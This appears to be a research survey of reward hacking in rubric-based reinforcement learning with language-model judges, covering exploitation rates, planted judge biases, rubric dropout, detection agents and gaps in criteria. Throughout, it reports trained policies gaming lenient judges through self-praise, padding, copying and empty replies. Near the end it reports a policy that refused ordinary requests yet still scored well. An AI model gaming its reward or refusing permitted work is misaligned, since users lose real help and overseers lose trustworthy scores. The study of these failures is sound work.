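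These experiments used another model's score as the "truth", so the results leave out any gap between that score and what people want. The language models that now grade rubrics also differ from the reward models of 2022, so the exact formula may not apply to them. But the general shape appears with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to direct preference optimization, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. Training on fixed pairs, as in the RLCF study, can therefore still lead to over-optimisation.

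### Counting the credits that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in training with rubrics and language-model judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They ran the training twice in each domain, changing only the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

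On the untrained policy's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were false passes.

To find out what training was adding, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge passes it at one checkpoint after failing it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

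exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the training judge newly credits 200 criteria of equal weight, and all three panel judges reject 78 of them. The exploitation rate is 78/200, or 39%. If only two panel judges reject another 20, the rate doesn't change, because only unanimous rejections count. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds.

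| Domain | Weak judge, first checkpoint | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two out of three new credits. With the strong judge, the rejection rate did not trend upward. The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

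The weak judge starts with an exploitation rate of 39%, despite 83% agreement, because untrained responses met only about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. The judge gave false passes on 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly failed 6.8%. By a rough calculation, it passed about 33% of criteria, and nearly a third of those passes were false. The agreement rate doesn't show this because it also counts the many criteria the judge correctly failed.

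A rising exploitation rate also doesn't have to mean that false passes are becoming more frequent. The rate is a share, so it rises if real improvements dry up while false passes continue at the same pace. Both probably happened here. The panel's own score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's score continued to rise and peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so it never gave a reason to stop. (The researchers found that a signal based on the policy's own probabilities did.)

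HealthBench showed a similar pattern. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the score of the policy trained against the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By those figures, it lost 19% of its gain, although the paper reports 25%. With the strong judge, the policy reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Training against the weak judge still improved the policy's score overall, but more than half of the run brought no further benefit.

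The strength of this evidence depends on the panel's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, scoring each judge by the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training judge did about as well as the panel members, scoring 80.2 and 80.1. A unanimous rejection by three models is better evidence than a single verdict, but some of the new credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The experts also graded responses from versions of GPT-4, not from the trained policies.

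Each configuration had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary between runs. The rates may also differ for instruction following, where a typical prompt has fewer criteria and states most of them openly.

### Three kinds of false pass

The four main runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. For each one, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the training judge was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples below are illustrations based on the shop owner's prompt and don't come from the study.

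| Kind of error | Share | Illustrative criterion | Reply that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The reply is warm but firm | It is warm throughout but agrees to everything the customer demands |
| The judge infers content that the reply doesn't state | 34.6% | The reply says that the shop can't give a delivery date | It says "We'll write as soon as we know more" |
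| The judge accepts a loose match in topic or meaning | 29.4% | The reply explains how to claim a refund | It mentions that the shop has a refund policy |

The judge's most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was passing a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. The judge did this even though the grading prompt told it to pass a criterion only if the response met every part. Splitting a criterion like "warm but firm" into two would probably work better, since the judge would have to grade firmness separately.

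The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and both domains. The mix also barely changed during training, so the policies apparently didn't move from one kind of error to another. The similarity between the judges suggests that a stronger judge from the same developer has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. However, models sorted the errors, and the model that explained them was a member of the panel.

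The taxonomy probably leaves out some errors that matter for instruction following. In all three kinds of error it covers, the judge credits something the response lacks. A judge can also overlook a violation, such as a reply that says "you'll have it before the weekend" despite a rule against promising a date. Medical and science rubrics contain few prohibitions, so these runs offer little evidence about how often training exploits that kind of mistake.

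### Following one run with two judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a much larger decline than Mahmoud and colleagues did. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from a different dataset, and both the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The reference judge costs at least 20 times as much per token, so it is affordable for occasional tests but not for grading every response during training.

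In the medical run with the largest policy, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

Yang and colleagues think the fixed rubric is part of the cause. Many rubrics contain the same generic criteria, such as "well-organized". If the policy learns that opening with a bulleted summary satisfies the judge on that criterion, it can use the same trick to earn a reward on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion. A developer who adds "the tone is appropriate" to every instruction-following rubric could give the policy a similar criterion to exploit.

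### Could the reference judge be wrong instead?

A growing gap between two judges doesn't show which one is making the mistakes, since the reference judge may be too strict. Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias would move every point on the reference judge's curve by the same amount, so it couldn't make that curve fall while the other judge's curve rises. They therefore base their case on the change in the gap, not its size.

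This answers the objection only if the reference judge's bias stays constant as the policy changes. Suppose the reference judge is more likely to mark a criterion as unmet when a response contains a long list. As the policy learns to write more long lists, that judge's scores would fall even if the responses met just as many criteria. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule this out.

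The first of two further kinds of evidence is a breakdown of the verdicts at step 600. In medicine, the training judge passed 87.7% of criteria and the reference judge passed 48.7%. Only 2.5% of criteria failed with the training judge but passed with the reference judge. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely in one direction, which could mean either that the training judge is lenient or that the reference judge is strict.

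The responses themselves are better evidence, and they suggest that the policy was not improving. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the maximum length without finishing.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the same training judge, scores from both their panel and the HealthBench grader also peaked and then fell. These declines were small, so they support the direction of the change more than its size. The most convincing check would be for people to grade responses from before and after the peak without knowing which were which, but neither study did this.

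### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

To make tricks less reliable, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria when they calculate the reward, a method they call rubric dropout. At each training step they drop a chosen fraction of a prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keep at least three. They calculate the rewards for all 16 responses to the prompt from the same remaining criteria, so that the rewards are comparable. The selection changes the next time the prompt comes up. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading. Tests always use the full rubric.

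Suppose one step leaves out "not defensive" and "three bullet points" from the shop owner's rubric. The remaining criteria are the word limit (weight 0.5), "warm but firm" (weight 1) and "no promised date" (weight 1). Reply A gets 1.0. Replies B, C and D each fail one of the heavier criteria and get 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. If the judge had wrongly passed reply D as not defensive, the mistake would not affect this step.

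Over many steps, dropout doesn't change the average direction of training very much. If each criterion has an independent chance f of being left out, a reply's expected lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is (1 − f) times its usual lead. What dropout adds is noise, with a variance of:

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

Here δₖ is the reply's verdict on criterion k minus the group's average verdict. Suppose half the criteria are left out on average, and two replies each lead their group by 1 point. The first gets the whole point from one criterion, and the second gets a quarter of a point from each of four. The expected lead is 0.5 for both, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first reply and 0.25 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as the intuition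 behind the method, not as a proven explanation.

The table gives the reference judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, and the highest score that the policy without dropout reached at any point.

| Domain and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
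| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% | 67.5% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% | 63.2% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% | 50.3% |

Dropout improved the late scores in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7 points, and left the other unchanged. It slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The training judge also continued to pass many criteria that the reference judge rejected. For the same policy, these made up 29.5% of all criteria with dropout and 37.3% without it.

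In all six rows, the peak without dropout is higher than any of the late scores with it. A developer who can use a reference judge would therefore gain more by stopping at the right checkpoint than by using dropout and continuing to train. The peaks are slightly too high because each is the best of about 30 measurements, but luck can't explain differences of 10 points or more in science. Dropout would be more useful when the developer doesn't know where the peak is.

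The smaller gains may not be reliable, because nearly every score comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2% in one run (the figure in the table) and 23.1% in a second run with the same settings, no better than without dropout. Two runs with the same settings can therefore differ by 3 points, more than any of the other gains in medicine. The gains in science are larger, so they are less likely to be due to variation between runs.

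Dropout works less well when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If a rubric has three versions of "well-organized" and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time, so at least one usually remains to reward the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similarly worded criteria together. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six comparisons. The largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two runs with ordinary dropout, so it probably overstates the benefit.

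Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Yang and colleagues tested only weighted sums. An all-or-nothing reward might be more sensitive to this problem, since a reply that broke a rule would get full marks whenever that rule was dropped.

### Planting a bias in the judge

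In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which mistakes a judge makes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to score the response against its rubric and another to look for a chosen feature. The training reward is:

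reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

A reply that scores 0.6 on the rubric and lacks the feature gets a reward of 0.6, while a worse reply that scores 0.4 but has the feature gets a 0.5 bonus, for a total of 0.9. The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to earn more of the bonus at the expense of its rubric score.

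They planted four preferences, one at a time: for particular words, for phrases of blessing or reassurance, for a rigid format, and for responses that praise themselves. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. They ran each bias once on HealthBench and once on VerInstruct, the instruction-following prompts from *VerIF*, so half of these results come directly from instruction following.

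Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues date its onset to the step at which the bonus adds noticeably to the average reward and the feature is common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

| Planted preference | Onset on VerInstruct | Odds ratio | Onset on HealthBench | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
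| Particular words | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Reassuring tone | No hacking | – | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Rigid format | Step 301 | 0.86 | No hacking | – |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio shows whether the feature tended to appear in good responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a response with a rubric score above 0.5 has the feature, divided by the same odds for the other responses. For example, if 10% of good responses and 17% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54. On each dataset, features with higher ratios led to earlier hacking. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a good response, so a feature that often appears in good responses becomes more common even without its bonus. With only six runs, the pattern is plausible but not established.

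If this holds, the biases that training exploits first will be hard to recognise because they look like signs of quality. For example, replies that aren't defensive often open sympathetically. A judge that treats a sympathetic opening as evidence that a reply isn't defensive will be right much of the time before training, and the policy will quickly learn to exploit this.

In the two runs without hacking, the feature was probably so rare in that kind of response that the policy seldom received the bonus. Longer training might have changed this. How easily the policy can produce a feature also affects how fast the feature spreads. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the chosen words every time but the rigid format only 66% of the time. In most of the hacked runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the onset. In the format run, it took about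 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and doubling the bonus made almost no difference.

The VerInstruct policies also took IFBench, on which programs do the grading:

| Policy | IFBench, strict | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.7% | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3% | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bias for particular words | 27.3% | 9.5 |
| Trained with a bias for a rigid format | 27.3% | 7.0 |
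| Trained with a bias for self-praise | 23.7% | 10.5 |

All three hacked policies followed instructions less well than the untrained one, and no judge's leniency or strictness can explain the difference. The self-praising policy scored 8 points lower on IFBench, or about 24 of its 300 prompts. Some of that drop may come directly from the added text, since a closing line of praise can break a length limit or a required ending, but the user would still have received a response that broke the instruction. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses, the same policy scored slightly higher than the untrained one, so that benchmark alone would not have shown the decline.

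These experiments show that a policy can exploit a consistent bias, but not how often real judges have one. A bonus of 0.5 is also large on a scale from 0 to 1. In further runs on HealthBench, Wang and colleagues varied the bonus for particular words. With a bonus of 0.3, hacking began at step 133 instead of step 91, and with a bonus of 1.0 it began at step 70. A smaller bias may therefore delay hacking without preventing it.

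The rubric score is also imperfect, because the judge that produces it has its own biases. Two of the researchers graded responses from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That is reasonably close, but the sample is small and the graders weren't independent of the study.

### Detecting hacking from the training log

Wang and colleagues knew the onset in these runs, so they could test whether an agent would find it without seeing the two parts of the reward. The agent received the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from each step. It compared early and late responses, looked for a feature that had become more common, and then narrowed down when the increase began.

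The best version of the agent found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in every run but dated it less accurately. Claude Code with an Opus model, for instance, put the start of hacking in the format run 180 steps too early. A simpler monitor, which checked a few responses at 16 points without comparing them over time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help.

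The agent could date the onset accurately and still misidentify the problem. In the HealthBench run where the judge was biased toward self-praise, a second version of the agent placed the onset within one step of the reference but described the problem as a formatting template. A developer who followed that diagnosis would have corrected the wrong part of the judge.

The published results cover only runs with hacking, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on runs without it. Each run also had a single planted bias that left visible traces in the text. A real judge may have several weaker biases, and a reply that only seems less defensive may contain no repeated phrase for the agent to find.

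## What do written criteria miss even when they are judged correctly?

A policy can earn full marks without fooling the judge if the rubric leaves out part of what the user wanted. The shop owner, for example, might get this reply:

> I'm so sorry your parcel is late. I know how frustrating the wait must be. Here is where things stand:
>
> - Your parcel hasn't reached you yet.
> - We take every late delivery seriously.
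> - We can't send a replacement at this stage.
>
> Thank you for bearing with us.

The reply has three bullet points and fewer than 50 words. It is warm, stays firm about the replacement, doesn't defend the shop, and doesn't promise a date. An accurate judge would pass all five criteria and give it a reward of 1.0, the same as reply A. But the customer learns nothing from it, including what the shop will do next, and will probably write again in a worse mood. The owner didn't ask for a next step because any competent employee would include one.

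A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because every verdict is already right. Training can even favour empty replies. Suppose empty replies meet all five criteria 95% of the time, while replies that explain a next step meet them 80% of the time, because a longer reply is more likely to imply a date or sound defensive. With all-or-nothing scoring, the average reward is 0.95 for empty replies and 0.80 for helpful ones, so training makes the empty ones more common.

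### Grading the same responses with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such gaps in a second experiment. They compared the final responses of the medical policy trained against their strong judge with those of the untrained policy on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, the panel of three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The same models judged both times, so differences in judging ability can't explain the reversal.

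For the comparison without rubrics, the panel rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

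(The changes come from unrounded ratings.) Each of the three models, taken separately, also gave the trained policy a lower overall rating.

The rubrics barely predicted the panel's overall preference. On the 432 prompts without ties, the panel preferred the untrained policy 82% of the time when the rubrics favoured the trained one (304 of 373 prompts) and 86% of the time when the rubrics favoured the untrained one (51 of 59). Cohen's kappa between the rubric verdicts and the panel's overall choices is 0.02.

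The other training runs help separate the rubric's gaps from the judge's mistakes. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training against the weak judge and by 0.95 after training against the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Gaps in the rubrics probably explain some of the remaining decline, but they may not explain all of it, because the strong judge also made mistakes.

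### Rewards for including and for avoiding

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. They had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Inclusion criteria require a response to contain something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, while avoidance criteria require it to leave something out, such as a false medical statement. Inclusion criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and avoidance criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

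| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by untrained policy | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All inclusion criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
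| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Obeys another prohibition | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All avoidance criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met by 14.9 points and lowered the share of avoidance criteria met by 2.0 points. Given how the criteria were weighted, the first change raised the average score by about 13.4 points and the second lowered it by about 0.2, so the policy was barely penalized for breaking more prohibitions. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Over the same run, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

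Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They followed each prompt over eight checkpoints and found that responses meeting more inclusion criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of about 0.53. For avoidance criteria, the correlation was close to zero. But length and inclusion scores both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Testing the explanation would require training policies on the same prompts with different shares of avoidance criteria.

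Reweighting the existing criteria might not be enough. If inclusion and avoidance had each carried half of the weight, the trained policy's responses would still have scored about 6 points higher than the untrained policy's. A policy trained with those weights might have written different responses. But most of the verbosity that the panel disliked broke no criterion in the rubric, so changing the weights could not have penalised it.

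The same policy showed a weaker version of the pattern on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and rubric-based and holistic verdicts agreed on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% in the main test. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That could explain the better agreement, but not the smaller fall in the overall rating, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the holistic judges didn't see them. A likelier reason is that responses grew to only 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times in the main test.

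### Is the holistic verdict any better?

Holistic judges have biases too. Their best-known bias, a preference for long responses, would have helped the trained policy, so it can't explain why the panel preferred the shorter responses. The grading prompt might explain it, because the panel had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score and was told to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That instruction comes close to describing the two policies, so the overall ratings partly reflect what the judges were told to value.

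The scale for factual correctness also penalizes long responses, because it counts errors. A response with one or two wrong claims gets 5, one with three or four gets 3, and one with five or more gets 1. If a policy writes nearly three times as much and the same share of its claims is wrong, its rating falls. The claim counts suggest that something like this happened, because responses that met more inclusion criteria had more incorrect claims but no higher share of incorrect claims. The trained policy also met slightly more of the criteria that forbid false statements. An extra false claim can still harm a patient, but the lower rating is weak evidence that each of the policy's claims became more likely to be wrong.

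Users may also judge the responses differently from the panel. Someone worried about a rash may want four sentences, while a nurse preparing a leaflet may want every symptom on the list. No such users compared the responses, and the trained policy did better than the untrained one by the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. The experiment therefore shows a large conflict between the rubrics and one reasonable standard of overall quality, but it doesn't settle which is closer to what users want. Bias in the panel cannot explain the growth in length, however, because length was measured directly.

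### How much of this applies to instruction following?

The medical rubrics mostly listed facts that an expert would want but the user hadn't requested. Criteria taken from the instruction itself leave less for the policy to infer, and some directly limit what it can add, such as a 200-word maximum. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't sort the criteria of any instruction-following benchmark, so their 90.2% figure is weak evidence of the balance in those benchmarks.

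But many requests set no length limit, and the medical result may carry over to those. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts from real users, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge and human-written rubrics of about ten criteria each. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but after a statistical correction for length, it went from 28.2% to 28.0%. So the apparent gain came almost entirely with longer responses. The correction may also have removed some real improvement, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more.

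If the criteria mainly restrict what a response may contain, the policy can go wrong in the opposite direction, as with the empty reply to the shop's customer. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) observed this in retrieval-based answering, where a model answers a question from a set of passages. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model judged to be supported by the passages. The checker is usually right to accept a sentence copied from the passages. On a dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves.

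Training Qwen3.5-9B with this reward raised its score from 87.1 to 98.9. It also shortened the average answer from 74 words to 14, nearly doubled the share of copied text, and cut the exact-match score, which checks for the expected short answers, from 45.5 to 27.6. The remaining sentences were better supported but answered fewer of the questions. This evidence comes from question answering, but an instruction-following rubric made up mainly of limits and prohibitions would create a similar incentive.

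Whether copying is a fault depends on the user. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that answers with more copying contained fewer claims that contradicted the source, and they treated copying as a way to make models more reliable. Pham and colleagues' data also associate copied text with fewer unsupported claims. A copied paragraph would suit a customer who wants the exact wording of the refund policy, but not one who wants to know whether the policy covers her case. If a criterion only requires that sentences be supported, the copied paragraph passes in both cases.

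### When some responses have no score

An average can hide a gap in the criteria when the measure doesn't apply to every response. Pham and colleagues measure how often the passages fail to support the sentences a model wrote itself. An answer copied in full has no such sentences, so its error rate is 0 divided by 0. A program that averages the error rates for each policy may skip that answer.

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions. On average, 5% of its own sentences are unsupported in the 60 easy answers and 30% in the 40 hard ones, so the average over all 100 is 15%. After training, it copies the passages on every hard question and writes the easy answers as before. The 40 hard answers now have no score because they contain none of the policy's own sentences, and the average over the other 60 is 5%. The error rate seems to have fallen by two-thirds, although the policy hasn't become more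 accurate at anything. The new average establishes little, because the average over all 100 would be 3% if the missing scores were counted as 0% and 43% if they were counted as 100%.

Pham and colleagues guard against this by also counting the supported sentences in each answer that the policy wrote itself, a number that falls when the policy writes less. In a similar case, *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) measures the share of a model's quotations that appear word for word in the source, and reports the rate as undefined when the model produces no usable quotations. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions about a company's documents, warns against comparing its faithfulness scores directly across all configurations, because each score covers a different number and type of responses.

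Missing scores do less harm when the prompt alone determines which scores are missing. In their HealthBench analysis, Mahmoud and colleagues left a prompt out of a category's average if its rubric had no criteria in that category. This removed the same prompts before and after training, so the policy couldn't affect which ones counted. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of factual fine-tuning, does not use the candidate answers to decide which of its 512 questions have a usable answer key. It keeps all 512 in the denominator even though only 374 can earn credit, so every method has the same maximum score of 73.05%.

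Counting every missing score as a failure can be unfair too, since a policy is sometimes right not to answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, applied a standard faithfulness metric to 20 responses to check each for unsupported claims. The metric marked down all 20, including five that the author had judged clean, partly because it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. Instruction-following rubrics with conditional criteria also need a rule for scoring responses where the condition isn't met. If the shop owner writes "if you mention a refund, state the deadline", a reply that never mentions refunds could count as a pass, a failure or neither. Under any of these rules, a policy that learns to avoid the subject will change the average.

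### Adding criteria for what to avoid

The most direct remedy is to add the missing prohibition to the rubric. He et al. did this when their policy began to praise its own answers, and their examples suggest that it helped. But someone has to notice the fault first, and Yang et al. also point to the cost of writing such criteria. Rubric dropout avoids that cost, but it can't add a missing criterion.

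A prohibition can also lead the policy to replace one fault with another. Pham and colleagues tried a penalty for copying, which works much like a negative criterion, and it reduced the share of copied text from 38.8% in the untrained model to 11.8%. But the policy then declined to answer 64.5% of questions, up from 6.1%. In addition, 67.4% of its sentences contained so little information that the question alone supported them, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Its exact-match score fell to 20.2, lower than with no penalty.

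The penalty probably backfired because nothing else in the reward required an answer. Once copying was penalized, the next easiest way to be supported was to write an empty sentence. A ban on vague promises could likewise lead to empty replies from the shop unless another criterion requires a concrete next step. This is less likely if the rubric already requires the substance of an answer.

Pham and colleagues had more success by changing what earned credit. In their method, a sentence counts only if the passages support it, the model wrote it instead of copying it, and it adds something to the question. The training algorithm also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no benefit from a good one beside it. Across 20 combinations of model and test set, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones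 rose by 46%. The method avoided the damage done by the simpler reward, but two judges that compared whole answers still rated the results only about level with the untrained models'.

### Revising the criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria while the policy trains, so that the rubric can cover faults as they appear. One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, and its only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses mention this and get full marks, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Comparing the responses side by side reveals differences that the rubric doesn't cover.

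At each training step, the method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, compares each pair and writes weighted criteria for any meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria for the prompt. The judge then grades the responses on the old and new criteria together. One criterion produced this way requires the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", the fault that the medical rubrics failed to penalise.

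Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric, and that the verdicts are right. The error in the direction of training is then at most:

typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

Adding a criterion that belongs in the sum lowers this limit, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller error, because the actual error may already be far below the limit. A mistaken criterion also adds an error of its own. In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues treat it as desirable for a response to say that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this remark would train the policy to make a false claim.

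The results on general prompts favour the method, though less clearly after the correction for length:

| Training | Score on human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Fixed rubrics plus general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
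| Revised, control is the untrained policy | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Revised, control is the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The third row adds the same general requirements, taken from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, to every rubric. This simple addition raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.3 points over the fixed rubrics, while revising the criteria raised it by 2.4 or 3.5, depending on the control. Most of the benefit on that measure may therefore come simply from telling the judge to penalise irrelevant material. On the other three measures, the revised criteria had a clearer lead. All these scores depend on judges, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference.

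The method can only find faults that one response has and the other lacks. If every reply to the shop's customers omits a next step, comparing replies won't reveal the omission. Using the untrained policy as the control should help find faults that training has spread, because that policy's responses still lack them. But the results in the table don't clearly support this, since each control did better on some measures.

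People can also expose a missing criterion by comparing responses. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a way to infer a rubric's weights from a person's choices when the person can't state them directly. Each choice rules out the weights under which the rejected response would have scored at least as high. In a test with 80 evaluators and up to eight choices from each, the inferred weights still needed a separate check against further choices. Sometimes no set of weights fits a person's choices. For example, reply A and the empty reply both meet all five criteria, so they score the same under any weights. If the shop owner prefers reply A, her choice depends on something that isn't in the rubric.

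## What does reading the outputs show that scores do not?

Reading a model's outputs can reveal obvious failures that a judge may miss, such as refusing to write an essay. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that refused ordinary requests but still earned high scores from its training judge, from a larger reference judge and on a public benchmark. They discovered the refusals by reading the policy's responses.

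### Small judges trained to imitate a larger one

The study tested whether a judge is more useful in training if it reasons in writing before giving a score. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the model Mahmoud and colleagues had used as their strong training judge. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale of 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores.

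The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning along with its score, and then went through GRPO with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

The largest possible error is 9 points, so the reward for a valid score runs from 0 to 1. A judge that is 3 points off gets 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their answers in the right format, which they had failed to do 5% to 10% of the time.

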